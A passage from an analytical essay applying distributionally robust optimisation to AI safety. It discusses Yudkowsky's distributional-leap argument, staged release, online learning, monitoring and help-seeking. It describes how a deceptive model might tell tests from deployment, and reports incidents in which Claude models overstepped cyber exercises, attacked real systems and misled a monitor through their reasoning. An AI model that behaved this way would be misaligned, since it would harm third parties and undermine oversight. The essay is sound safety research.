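Engineers and operations researchers had argued over the same move for years before these papers appeared. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory out of work on mechanical reliability. Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, describes its robustness function as a measure of immunity to failure. The analyst starts from an estimate $\tilde u$ of some unknown quantity and surrounds it with nested neighbourhoods $U(\alpha,\tilde u)$ that grow with $\alpha$. If $r(x,u)$ is the performance of decision $x$ and $r_c$ the lowest acceptable performance, the robustness of $x$ is

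$$\hat\alpha(x) = \max\big\{\alpha \ge 0 : r(x,u) \ge r_c \text{ for every } u \in U(\alpha,\tilde u)\big\}.$$

The best decision is the one with the largest $\hat\alpha$. Stability is essentially a special case, in which the unknown quantity is a probability distribution, the estimate is $P$ and the neighbourhoods are KL balls. *What Makes A Good Decision?*, a 2011 paper by Ben-Haim and two co-authors, proposes robust satisficing more broadly, as the standard of rational choice whenever people can't meaningfully specify probabilities.

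The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has criticized info-gap theory since 2006. In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich (2022) equates info-gap robustness with the radius of stability, which engineers and mathematicians have used since the 1960s for small disturbances around a known operating point. Info-gap theory applies it to severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be "just a wild guess" and the truth is no more likely to be near the estimate than anywhere else. Sniedovich adds that it is easy to construct decisions that are robust near the estimate and fragile elsewhere.

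The reverse can also happen. Suppose an engineer must choose a mount for a machine that will vibrate at an unknown frequency, estimated at 100 cycles a minute but possibly anything up to 1,000. The first mount works between 70 and 130. The second works at every frequency except those between 110 and 115, where it resonates. Info-gap theory ranks the first mount higher because its robustness is 30 and the second's is 10, even though the first works over only 6% of the range and the second over 99.5%.

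Ben-Haim replies that the neighbourhoods usually expand without limit, so the analysis is not confined to a region around the estimate. The method also differs from ordinary worst-case analysis, which needs a known worst case. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) quotes a 2010 passage in which Ben-Haim says the method selects a policy "without ever specifying how wrong the model actually is". Sniedovich answers that the expansion stops at the first failure, so nothing further out can affect the ranking. Sniedovich is right on this point, because the first mount would still win if it failed at every frequency above 130.

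Ben-Haim (2012) offers a better defence, arguing that robust decisions sometimes have a good chance of success even though the analyst never states any probabilities. If the machine's frequency follows a normal distribution centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the first mount works 99.7% of the time and the second only about 91%. If every frequency up to 1,000 is equally likely, the second mount is far better. Which mount to buy depends on how wrong the estimate is likely to be, which info-gap theory does not require the engineer to specify.

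Sniedovich would rather examine the whole range of possibilities, or a representative sample of it. But an engineer who counts the frequencies at which each mount works is in effect treating all frequencies as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise a similar worry that the appeal of robust satisficing in long-term policy analysis may come from unstated probabilities.

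Part of Sniedovich's objection doesn't apply to stability. A model's risk is an average, so mixing more of a target distribution into $P$ changes the risk at a constant rate. A model therefore can't fail in a narrow band and recover further out in the same direction, as the second mount does. But the nearest harmful distribution may still lie in a direction in which the real distribution never shifts. This is why Model A looks more stable than Model B under arbitrary reweighting, even though B is much safer if only the patient mix changes.

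Stability is therefore reasonable for ranking designs when one design is the most stable at every relevant limit and the permitted changes are realistic. To decide whether the best design is good enough, someone must still judge which shifts are plausible. Cornfield and co-workers' argument also depended on this judgement, since it persuaded people only because a hidden factor nine times as common among smokers seemed implausible. The one-in-a-million system has a stability of 0.08 nats whether a company deploys it on a public website or for a few vetted employees. On the website, an attacker who knows how to trigger the failure can bring the failure rate to 1% by sending 1% of the requests, while the employees may never come close to that rate.

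## Two views on whether more capable AI stays inside a ball

Deciding which shifts are plausible is especially hard for AI systems whose abilities are still growing. Some researchers think a system able to cause a catastrophe will act in situations that nobody could have tested safely. Others think developers can keep each shift small, notice it in time, or recover from the errors it causes. Neither group uses DRO, but both make claims about how far the target distribution can lie from the source distribution, which can be restated as claims about the radius of a ball.

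### Why developers cannot rehearse a catastrophe

The best-known pessimistic argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI, a research institute in California. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The essay lists numbered reasons to expect that AI much smarter than people will kill everyone. Items 10 to 15 concern what Yudkowsky calls the "distributional leap". The argument in them is roughly as follows.

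1. Developers cannot train a system by letting it do lethal things and penalizing the results. They have to train it at a level of ability where it would be harmless even if its goals were bad.
2. No task that developers can rehearse cheaply and safely is powerful enough to stop other people from building dangerous AI. A system that could do so would have to work far outside its training.
3. Operating at a much higher level of intelligence is itself a drastic shift, because it gives the system new actions in the world and probably new ways of thinking.
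4. Many problems will not appear at harmless levels of ability. Yudkowsky's example is a system that behaves well on purpose to deceive its developers.
5. Some problems may appear only when the danger is real, such as what a system does once it has a genuine chance to overpower its developers. Training against an imitation of that chance would probably produce patches that break later.
6. Abilities may grow quickly, so that many of the conditions that kept the system safe fail at about the same time.

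Yudkowsky concludes that good behaviour learned in harmless conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones across a large shift. He argues in an earlier item that this has to work on the first critical try, because nobody can retrain a system after a fatal error. He expects that researchers with a hundred years and unlimited retries would succeed, and he does not claim that the problem is impossible in principle.

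The first premise is hard to dispute, but the others are mostly forecasts. Yudkowsky guesses that deception is the median alignment problem in order of appearance, so about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would appear only after deception does. The essay offers no evidence for this. The case for sudden failure rests on one example, human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for tens of thousands of years human behaviour broadly served that end. Then technology such as contraception arrived too fast for selection to respond.

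Yudkowsky grants that researchers can try to produce later problems early, in the laboratory. This helps only if they foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work on the real problems.

A narrower argument applies to tests and does not assume superintelligence. When developers test a system they do not yet trust, they must limit the harm it can do. To make the system useful, they must later let it act on the world, which gives it some power to do harm. Tests and deployment therefore always differ in at least this respect. A system that intends to pass the tests and misbehave afterwards can look for the difference. It can wait until it is sure it is not being tested, so it does not have to recognize every deployment. If the developers never tested it with next year's dates, for example, seeing such a date could be enough to rule out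 a test.

Measuring whether a system can tell tests from deployment is difficult for the same reason. Developers can disguise one set of tests as deployment and check whether the system behaves differently, but both sets are safe, and a clever system might correctly treat both as tests. Developers could also look for suspicion in the system's written reasoning or internal activity, but they would again need data from deployment to validate that measure. The argument is weaker for systems of limited ability. If skilled people try hard to find the telltale differences and fail, a system of roughly human ability may fail too.

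### Centre, distance and radius

In DRO terms, the centre $P$ is the distribution of situations in which developers train and test the system safely. Suppose a share $a$ of deployment situations gives the system an opportunity to do irreversible harm, and everything else stays the same. These situations have zero probability under $P$, so the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite, but the total variation distance is only $a$.

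That distance can be tiny. Suppose the loss is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and the risk under $P$ is zero. If the system handles 10 million tasks a day and one in a million offers an opportunity for catastrophe, the distance is one in a million. The total variation certificate at that radius is also one in a million, which allows ten catastrophes a day, one for every opportunity. So the certificate can give no protection against a "leap" even when the distance is very small.

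The same problem arises with a Wasserstein ball. Suppose each dangerous situation lies at a distance $h$ from a harmless test that resembles it. The Wasserstein distance is then $ah$, and the bound for yes/no failures is $ah/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between safe and failing inputs. To get a bound below $a$, the analyst must prove that $\Delta$ is larger than $h$, and therefore that the system does not fail in any of the dangerous situations. Harmless tests cannot establish this. It could in principle be proved from the network's weights, but current methods are too loose or too slow for large networks.

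A certificate covers one model with fixed parameters $\theta$. A more capable successor has different parameters, so its risk can change even if it meets the same situations, and the old certificate does not apply to it. The successor may also act in ways that put it in new situations, which changes $Q$.

Some researchers object that calling all this a distribution shift explains very little. Developers would not have released a system that caused catastrophes in training, so any catastrophe after release happens under conditions that differ from training in some way, and the label fits whatever the cause. Conditions in the world also change all the time, mostly without harm. And the shift may result from the danger instead of causing it. Humans became dangerous to other species because of skills they developed in their ancestral environment, and then used those skills to change the environment.

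Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that misbehaviour under distribution shift is behind many safety failures, but lists several exceptions, including problems that were present in training but too rare to notice. A system with a one-in-a-million failure rate will probably pass 10,000 tests, then fail about ten times in ten million uses without any shift. The people judging a system in training may also fail to recognize its behaviour as bad. A larger radius would not help in either case, but more tests would help in the first and better judges in the second.

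Distribution shift is therefore a useful explanation only when someone makes a falsifiable claim about what changed and by how much, as an analyst must when defining a ball. But the point about causes still stands, because the distance between situations does not measure a system's ability to create new ones.

### Releasing a system in stages

Staged release is the most direct way to keep a shift small. Developers give a system to a few users, measure how it does, and redraw the ball around the new data before widening access, so the radius only has to cover the shift from one stage to the next.

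Suppose complex admissions at the invented hospital rise by 10 percentage points a year, only the patient mix can change, and the hospital will not accept an error rate above 15%. It certifies that Model A's error rate will be at most 10% in the first year. At the end of that year it measures an error rate of 10%, redraws the ball, and certifies A at 12.5% for the second year and then at 15% for the third. The certificate for the fourth year would be 17.5%, so the hospital stops using the model before the error rate passes the limit. The hospital does not need to predict at the start how far the mix will eventually move.

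All three certificates were correct, yet the error rate doubled. Small steps can add up to a large shift, since by the triangle inequality $j$ steps of radius $r$ can take the target distribution up to $jr$ from the original. The stopping rule protects the hospital because the hospital can measure the errors after each step and survive them in the meantime.

Neither condition is easy to meet for catastrophes. Suppose a developer plans a first stage of 1,000 tasks and wants the expected number of catastrophes to be at most 0.01. With a total variation ball, the radius must be at most 1 in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that new kinds of situation make up less than that share, the developer would have to observe about 300,000 cases without finding one, but the stage contains only 1,000. The figure of 300,000 comes from 0.99999^300,000, which is about 0.05. The developer could collect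 more cases by recording users' requests without letting the system act on them, but those records would leave out situations the system creates by acting.

AI companies use a similar step-by-step argument when they move from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's current models are unlikely to have severe and widespread misalignment (goals or tendencies that the developers did not intend) that nobody has noticed. It supports this partly with the company's experience with earlier models, but lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

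Past steps between models have varied in size. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic considered a model it was using internally in August noticeably better than its predecessor at many tasks. It considered this a smaller leap than Mythos Preview in April, the first model able to find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities automatically. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" this ability. An analyst who had set a radius from the steps between earlier models would have had no data on this ability.

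### Learning from errors after release

Online learning offers guarantees without a ball, and the cases do not have to come from a fixed distribution. The system keeps learning from the cases it receives, and the theory bounds its regret, the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of a comparison model on the same cases.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano applies this idea to AI in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain is important. This requires that AI systems cannot corrupt their training or seize resources faster than developers can retrain them.

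To state this formally, let $y_t$ be the system's output at step $t$ and $y_t^*$ the output of an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and an aligned model makes every later decision. Let $B$ be the largest difference that one output can make to this utility, and $k$ the number of steps before the system can learn from a decision. Over $T$ decisions, the goal is a total utility within a constant multiple of

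$$B\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

of what an aligned model would have achieved.

The argument for $k = 1$ turns the total shortfall into a sum over single decisions. If the system chooses $y_t$ and an aligned model takes over at the next step, the expected utility is $U_t(y_t)$, which is the same thing as $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. Neighbouring terms therefore cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big] = U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T).$$

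The right-hand side is the utility of making aligned decisions throughout minus the utility the system achieves. Each term on the left is the shortfall from one decision, and the system can train on it. By a standard theorem, stochastic gradient descent (the usual way of adjusting a network's weights) keeps the sum below a multiple of $B\sqrt{T}$ if the training loss is convex and the aligned model is fixed.

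If the multiple is 1 and utility is scaled so that $B = 1$, the system could lose at most 10,000 over 10,000 decisions, and the bound is 100, or 1% of that. If retraining takes 100 decisions, the bound rises to 10,000, which is vacuous because it equals the maximum loss. With the same retraining time, the bound after a million decisions is 100,000, or 10% of the maximum loss. If a single decision can destroy the value of all 10,000 decisions in the first example, then $B$ is 10,000, and even with immediate retraining the bound is a million, which is 100 times the maximum loss of 10,000.

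So the bound requires no assumption about how far the distribution moves, but it does require that people can survive and correct the errors. Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on this. Christiano offers the low-stakes case as a subproblem to solve first, leaves catastrophes for separate work, and does not claim that the stakes are low in the real world. The mathematics does not address whether safeguards can make them low by ensuring that no system can do much damage before someone retrains it.

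Christiano imagines a low-stakes world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Conditions there can still deteriorate gradually if people cannot understand what the systems are doing. Online learning would not prevent this, because someone has to score the system's decisions for it to learn, and Christiano acknowledges that nobody can compute the true utilities. The convexity assumption also fails for neural networks. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold anyway, partly because a good alignment method must already make the aligned model easy for training to find, though his argument is informal.

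### Noticing the shift and asking for help

Developers who do not retrain continuously can still monitor the system for harmful shifts. Suppose complex admissions double unnoticed, raising Model A's error rate from 7.5% to 10%. A statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the rise needs about 1,370 patients with known outcomes. By then the model has made about 34 more errors than it would have at the old rate. If the hospital repeats the test on new patients every month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year with no shift (1 − 0.95¹²). Continuous monitoring therefore needs a stricter threshold, which makes it take longer to detect a real shift.

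A hospital may tolerate 34 extra errors, but if one of them is catastrophic, the alarm comes too late. Anthropic's report therefore discusses reversible and irreversible threats separately. It also distinguishes monitoring that reviews a model's activity afterwards from controls that block an action before it happens. Only controls that block the action can prevent irreversible harm.

Plaut proposes that the system recognize unfamiliar cases and ask for help. Training cannot cover every situation, and in some new ones the training data cannot determine the right action. Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then finds a vase in its way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Constant human supervision would settle such cases but becomes impractical with many systems. A system that asks only when it is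 unsure, and does nothing risky while it waits, takes much less of people's time.

Asking for help brings $Q$ closer to $P$ by removing unfamiliar cases from the ones the system decides alone. Suppose 10% of cases are entirely new and the rest are unchanged. If the system hands over 90% of the new cases and none of the familiar ones, new cases make up 0.01/0.91 = 1.1% of what remains. The total variation distance falls from 0.10 to 0.011, which tightens the certificate. If the system asks at random, new cases still make up 10% of what remains, and the ball has to be as large as before.

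In experiments by Plaut and co-workers with the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. They also let agents hand over control to a mentor, and compared several rules for when to do so. Two established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than handing over at random at the start of a level. Plaut suggests that moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than those methods usually face.

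Two simple rules worked best. The first has the agent ask when its most likely action has a low probability. The second has it ask with a fixed probability at every step, which makes it more likely to ask in longer levels. At 1% per step, the agent would ask at least once in about 39% of levels that last 50 steps and over 99% of those that last 500. Plaut notes that the second rule works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. An agent with a harmful mistaken goal could do the damage before it asked.

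Plaut also accepts that a deceptive system would hide its uncertainty. The proposal is meant to be used during training to produce systems that are unsure of their true objective and so have a reason to ask. It is not meant to catch a system already working against its developers, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky most.

### Whether good behaviour grows with capability

The approaches so far try to control the shift. A more optimistic claim is that larger shifts matter less as systems improve, because good behaviour generalizes along with ability. Yudkowsky expects the opposite, because he thinks capabilities generalize further than alignment. He argues that training corrects a system's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but nothing in training reveals when its goals match the developers' intentions on every test and differ elsewhere.

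One objection to the evidence from evolution is that natural selection could shape people's minds only through their genes, whereas developers adjust a network directly. Yudkowsky mentions a version of this objection and dismisses it as a rationalization, arguing that evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. His argument is a reason to take the example seriously, but it does not answer the objection that selection acted only through genes.

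Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, offer what looks like a mathematical argument for the optimistic side. They study in-context learning, where a model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Their model is a single layer of a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each task is to predict a number from $d$ inputs using a linear formula. The ball contains all distributions of tasks within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of a test distribution $Q_0$, which they assume is known. Their bound on worst-case risk is

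$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_0}[\ell] + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N} + O\Big(\frac1N\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt and $m$ is the dimension of the network's attention heads, a measure of its size. If the second term dominates, the radius at which risk rises by a fixed amount grows like $\sqrt m$. A network four times as large could then tolerate twice the shift.

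The theorem does not show that size causes this improvement. The paper also shows that the fully trained network makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard statistical formula that does not contain $m$. Fully trained networks of different sizes would therefore give identical answers to every prompt and have the same worst-case risk at every radius. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ comes from an assumption about how sensitivity scales with size. Zhang, Zhang and Liu verified their main derivations with the proof checker Lean, but this confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions.

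Growth like $\sqrt m$ also cannot continue indefinitely, even if the assumption is right, because the bound's third term does not depend on $m$. With the paper's value of $C_2 = 1/2$ and a largest acceptable rise in risk of $\varepsilon$, the bound cannot certify a radius above $\sqrt{2\varepsilon\sqrt N}$. With 16 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this limit is 0.89 for a network of any size.

The experiments provide some evidence that larger models are more robust to one kind of error. In simulated tasks, the safe radius grew roughly as $m^{0.45}$. Zhang, Zhang and Liu also gave 21 small language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, classification tasks in which some examples had wrong labels. They defined the safe radius as the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples in the prompt, the radius rose from 0.44 to 0.51 to 0.59 across three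 models from one family as the number of parameters increased sixfold. With four examples, however, a model with 7 billion parameters scored slightly lower than one with 3 billion. By definition, models that were below 70% accuracy even with correct labels had a radius near zero.

These results are about competence at a fixed set of tasks. A model that classifies correctly despite bad examples is better at the task, but this does not show that it will behave well when its abilities give it new options. The theory also assumes the tasks stay the same as the network grows, so it leaves out the shift that Yudkowsky expects greater capability to cause.

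The optimistic claim is hard to test on the strongest models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game them. An improving score is then consistent with either side's prediction.

### When limited capability is part of the evidence of safety

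In October 2026 METR, an organization that independently evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training were effective. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

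Relying on a model's limited capability is risky because the guarantee weakens as models become more capable. As an invented example, suppose evaluators can show only that a model has at most a 20% chance of attempting something catastrophic, and that it would succeed in 0.1% of attempts. The risk is then at most 0.02%. If its successor would succeed in half of its attempts, the bound rises to 10%, even though the evaluators have learned nothing new about what either model would try to do.

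That ability is growing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. This difficulty weakens staged release, which depends on knowing how large each step was. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated AI research, which helps only if the company notices when a model crosses it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

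Anthropic has also raised its own estimate of the chance that its models will tamper with an organization's systems or decisions, from "very low" in February to "low" in August, after several security incidents, according to SiliconANGLE. Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI, even over months. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have slowed their reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for their actions, to improve safety. Slower training gives evaluators more time to measure each step, but their tests still have to be safe.

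## Whether new tools and situations can lie inside a ball

Yudkowsky expects more capable systems to take new actions and meet new situations, which would have zero probability under the source distribution $P$. If a more capable system instead meets mostly familiar situations in new proportions, an analyst can describe the shift as a reweighting of $P$. A simple way to compare these possibilities is to add one tool to an existing agent and keep everything else the same.

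### An agent with an untested tool

Suppose an AI agent fails in 0.1% of test sessions. Its developer then adds an untested tool for making payments, and the agent uses it in 5% of sessions. The other 95% resemble the tests. Sessions with payments have probability zero under the test distribution $P$ but 5% under the new distribution $Q$. $Q$ is therefore not absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, so no KL or chi-squared ball around $P$ contains it.

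An analyst who overlooks this can be falsely reassured by the certificate. If the agent's true failure probability under $P$ were zero, the KL certificate would be 0% at every radius, even if the agent failed in every payment session, because the ball excludes those sessions by definition.

A total variation ball of radius 0.05 can contain $Q$, which gives a certificate of 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%. The Hellinger distance is $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{0.95}}$, or 0.159, and at that distance Weber and colleagues' theorem gives 6.5%. As with the recoloured digits, both certificates would hold even if every new case failed.

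Even the distance of 0.05 depends on the assumption that the agent behaves as before whenever it doesn't use the tool. Developers usually list an agent's tools in its prompt, so adding a tool changes the prompt in every session. If the analyst counts the prompt as part of the situation, the total variation distance is 1 and the certificate is 100%.

A Wasserstein ball can give a much lower figure. Suppose the Wasserstein distance between tested sessions and payment sessions is 2 on the analyst's scale. Only 5% of sessions change, so $Q$ is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 from $P$. If the failure rate changes by at most 2 percentage points per unit of distance, the shift adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the 0.1% failure rate under $P$, which gives a Lipschitz bound of 0.3%.

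The improvement from 5.1% comes entirely from the assumed slope, which implies that the agent fails in at most 0.1% + 2 × 2% = 4.1% of payment sessions. Tests with the old tools can only check the slope between old tools. A new tool that deletes the files matching a pattern can destroy data, even though its description may differ by only a word from that of an old tool that lists them, and the agent may call both in the same way.

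Bounds computed from the network's weights don't solve this problem. They limit how much the agent's output can change, but the harm from a given output depends on the tool that receives it. Gokavarapu and colleagues assume covariate shift, which excludes cases where a new tool changes the harm from the same output.

### Testing the tool first

The developer can test the payment tool before release, which adds payment sessions to $P$ and so moves the centre of the ball. If the agent completes 299 representative payment sessions without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 1% of such sessions (0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05). If the 0.1% failure rate for other sessions still holds, the overall risk is at most 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.145%. The ball then only has to cover differences between how testers and users make payments.

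This works well for one tool, but tools also interact. An agent might be safe with either a tool that reads private files or one that posts on a public website, yet leak the files when it has both. Adding a tool to an agent that already has 30 creates 30 new pairs and 435 new groups of three. At 299 tests each, testing the pairs takes about 9,000 tests and testing the groups of three takes about 130,000.

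Testing a powerful tool can also cause the harm that the tests are meant to prevent. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

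Those runs provided information that no ball could. They suggest a failure rate of about 21% for this model and exercise, whereas a total variation certificate would have to allow 100%. Testers can gather evidence more safely by simulating the tool, but $P$ then contains the simulated tool, and the distance to the real one is still unknown.

### Measuring distance by the features that matter

Another reply is that the payment tool only looks new because the analyst is comparing the wrong things. Suppose the agent fails in 1% of sessions that involve an irreversible action, and never otherwise. Irreversible actions occur in 10% of tested sessions, which gives the overall failure rate of 0.1%. Payments are irreversible, so the share rises to 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%. Measured on this feature alone, the KL divergence is

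$$0.145\ln\frac{0.145}{0.10} + 0.855\ln\frac{0.855}{0.90} \approx 0.010 \text{ nats},$$

instead of infinity, and the risk is only 0.145%.

For this to work, the features $\phi(Z)$ must capture everything about a session that affects the expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell \mid \phi(Z)] = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell \mid \phi(Z)].$$

If the agent actually fails in 40% of payment sessions, because payments cause errors that other irreversible actions do not, its overall risk is about 2.1%. The measured divergence is still 0.010 nats.

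A new situation may also combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way. Suppose testers have tested irreversible actions on the user's own account and reversible actions on other people's accounts, but never an irreversible action on someone else's account. That combination has zero probability under $P$, so the KL divergence is infinite again.

The analyst would need fewer tests if each feature contributed separately to the loss and the contributions added up. With ten yes/no features, the analyst would need one kind of test without any of the features and one with each feature alone, for a total of 11 instead of 1,024. Gokavarapu and colleagues prove that a model with this additive form can be broken down into separate contributions in only one way, given a convention for the constant term and reference data in which the features vary independently. They caution that a unique breakdown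 of the model need not identify causes in the world. Contributions also don't always add up, as with the agent that leaks files only when it has both tools.

To show that they know the relevant features, developers would need to find that the agent's behaviour stays the same when they change other details of a session, and responds as predicted when they change the features. They could also set aside some existing tools, use the features to predict how often the agent fails with those tools, and test the predictions. Success would be good evidence about similar tools, but weaker evidence about a tool that developers add because it does something no earlier tool could do.

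### Simulated exercises with a real internet connection

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four accidents that led Anthropic to run experiments of the first kind. Each happened during an exercise in which a Claude model had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. The testers told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. They had not specified which systems were off limits, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off, as is standard in such tests.

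The models would have received the same instructions in a properly isolated exercise, so a distance measured between the initial prompts would have been zero. But in this case, their actions could affect real people.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a real company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model decided that it was in a replica of the internet and stopped once it realized that the internet was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after failing to abort its task.

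In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models apparently believed their targets were simulated. In September, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from its run, they judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of cases.

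Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults before and does not consider them a new kind of misalignment. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they did. But it had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. The incidents fit the idea that a new situation can bring out familiar behaviour, though this was much easier to see afterwards. Earlier tests had not led Anthropic to expect behaviour this severe.

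To find out which features mattered, Anthropic edited what Mythos 5 had just read at points in the original record and re-ran it from there. Stronger signs that the internet was real, added just before the model committed to publishing the package, raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. One unambiguous statement that the system was live and public stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

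The timing of a reminder to stay within the exercise had a larger effect than most of the evidence about whether the environment was real. The reminder stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, 55% when it came one turn earlier, and 40% when it came three turns earlier. An analyst who defined distance by how real the environment looked would have placed situations far apart even though the model acted the same way in them, and might have left out the number of turns since the last reminder.

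The features also differed between models. Clues that the attack was unauthorized made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. A distance that fits one model may therefore not fit its successor. These experiments are limited because most started from records in which the model was already misbehaving, and because the simulated responses may have been unrealistic.

The analyst also needs to measure the features without relying on the system's own account of its situation. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

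Anthropic has since built a fully simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the rates to the real world. It also suggests that models may often assume they are in a simulation because much of their training is simulated. If so, simulated training creates some of the difference in behaviour that testers are trying to measure.

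### Shifts that a system causes

The reminders became less effective as Mythos 5 added more of its own actions to the record. More generally, an agent's actions determine much of what it encounters next, so small differences can accumulate within a session. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of entering an untested kind of situation, and never returns to the tested ones. After 100 steps, it will have left the tested situations in 63% of sessions (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and Mythos 5's run lasted almost 1,900 actions.

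Ordinary predictive models can also change what they are predicting. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges high interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. The paper represents such effects with a distribution map, which assigns to each model $\theta$ the distribution $P_\theta$ that results from using it. The model's performative risk is its expected loss under that distribution, $\mathbb{E}_{P_\theta}[\ell(\theta,Z)]$.

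This can change which model is better. Suppose doctors refer complex patients to the invented hospital more often if its model handles them well. Complex admissions then rise to 20% with Model A and 40% with Model B. B has the lower error rate at either mix, but its performative risk is 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 14% = 10.4%, against 10.0% for A. A single ball that covers both mixes needs a radius of 0.3. This raises A's certificate to 15%, because the ball includes patients whom A would never attract.

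Decision-dependent balls avoid this by giving each model its own set of distributions:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in B(\theta)}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)].$$

For the hospital, the radius would be 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (Luo and Mehrotra, 2018) shows that the usual duals still work for Wasserstein and f-divergence balls, because the inner maximum treats the decision as fixed. Once the analyst has the right ball, certifying a finished model is therefore no harder than with a ball that doesn't depend on the decision. To find the ball, Luo and Mehrotra suggest collecting data under past or trial decisions and extrapolating to new ones. Their main results assume a fixed, finite list of possible scenarios, so the analyst would have to think of the payment tool's effects in advance.

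*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) starts from an estimated distribution map and draws a KL ball around the distribution the map predicts for each model. Its guarantee holds if each ball contains the model's true distribution. This requires the true distribution to give zero probability to any event that has zero probability under the predicted one.

In one of their experiments, applicants for credit respond linearly to a scoring model with nine parameters. Data from three versions of the model show how applicants respond to changes in two of the parameters, but an analyst may have to guess how they respond to changes in the other seven. Learning the whole response would take ten versions. For a network with billions of parameters, the analyst would need much stronger assumptions about which changes matter.

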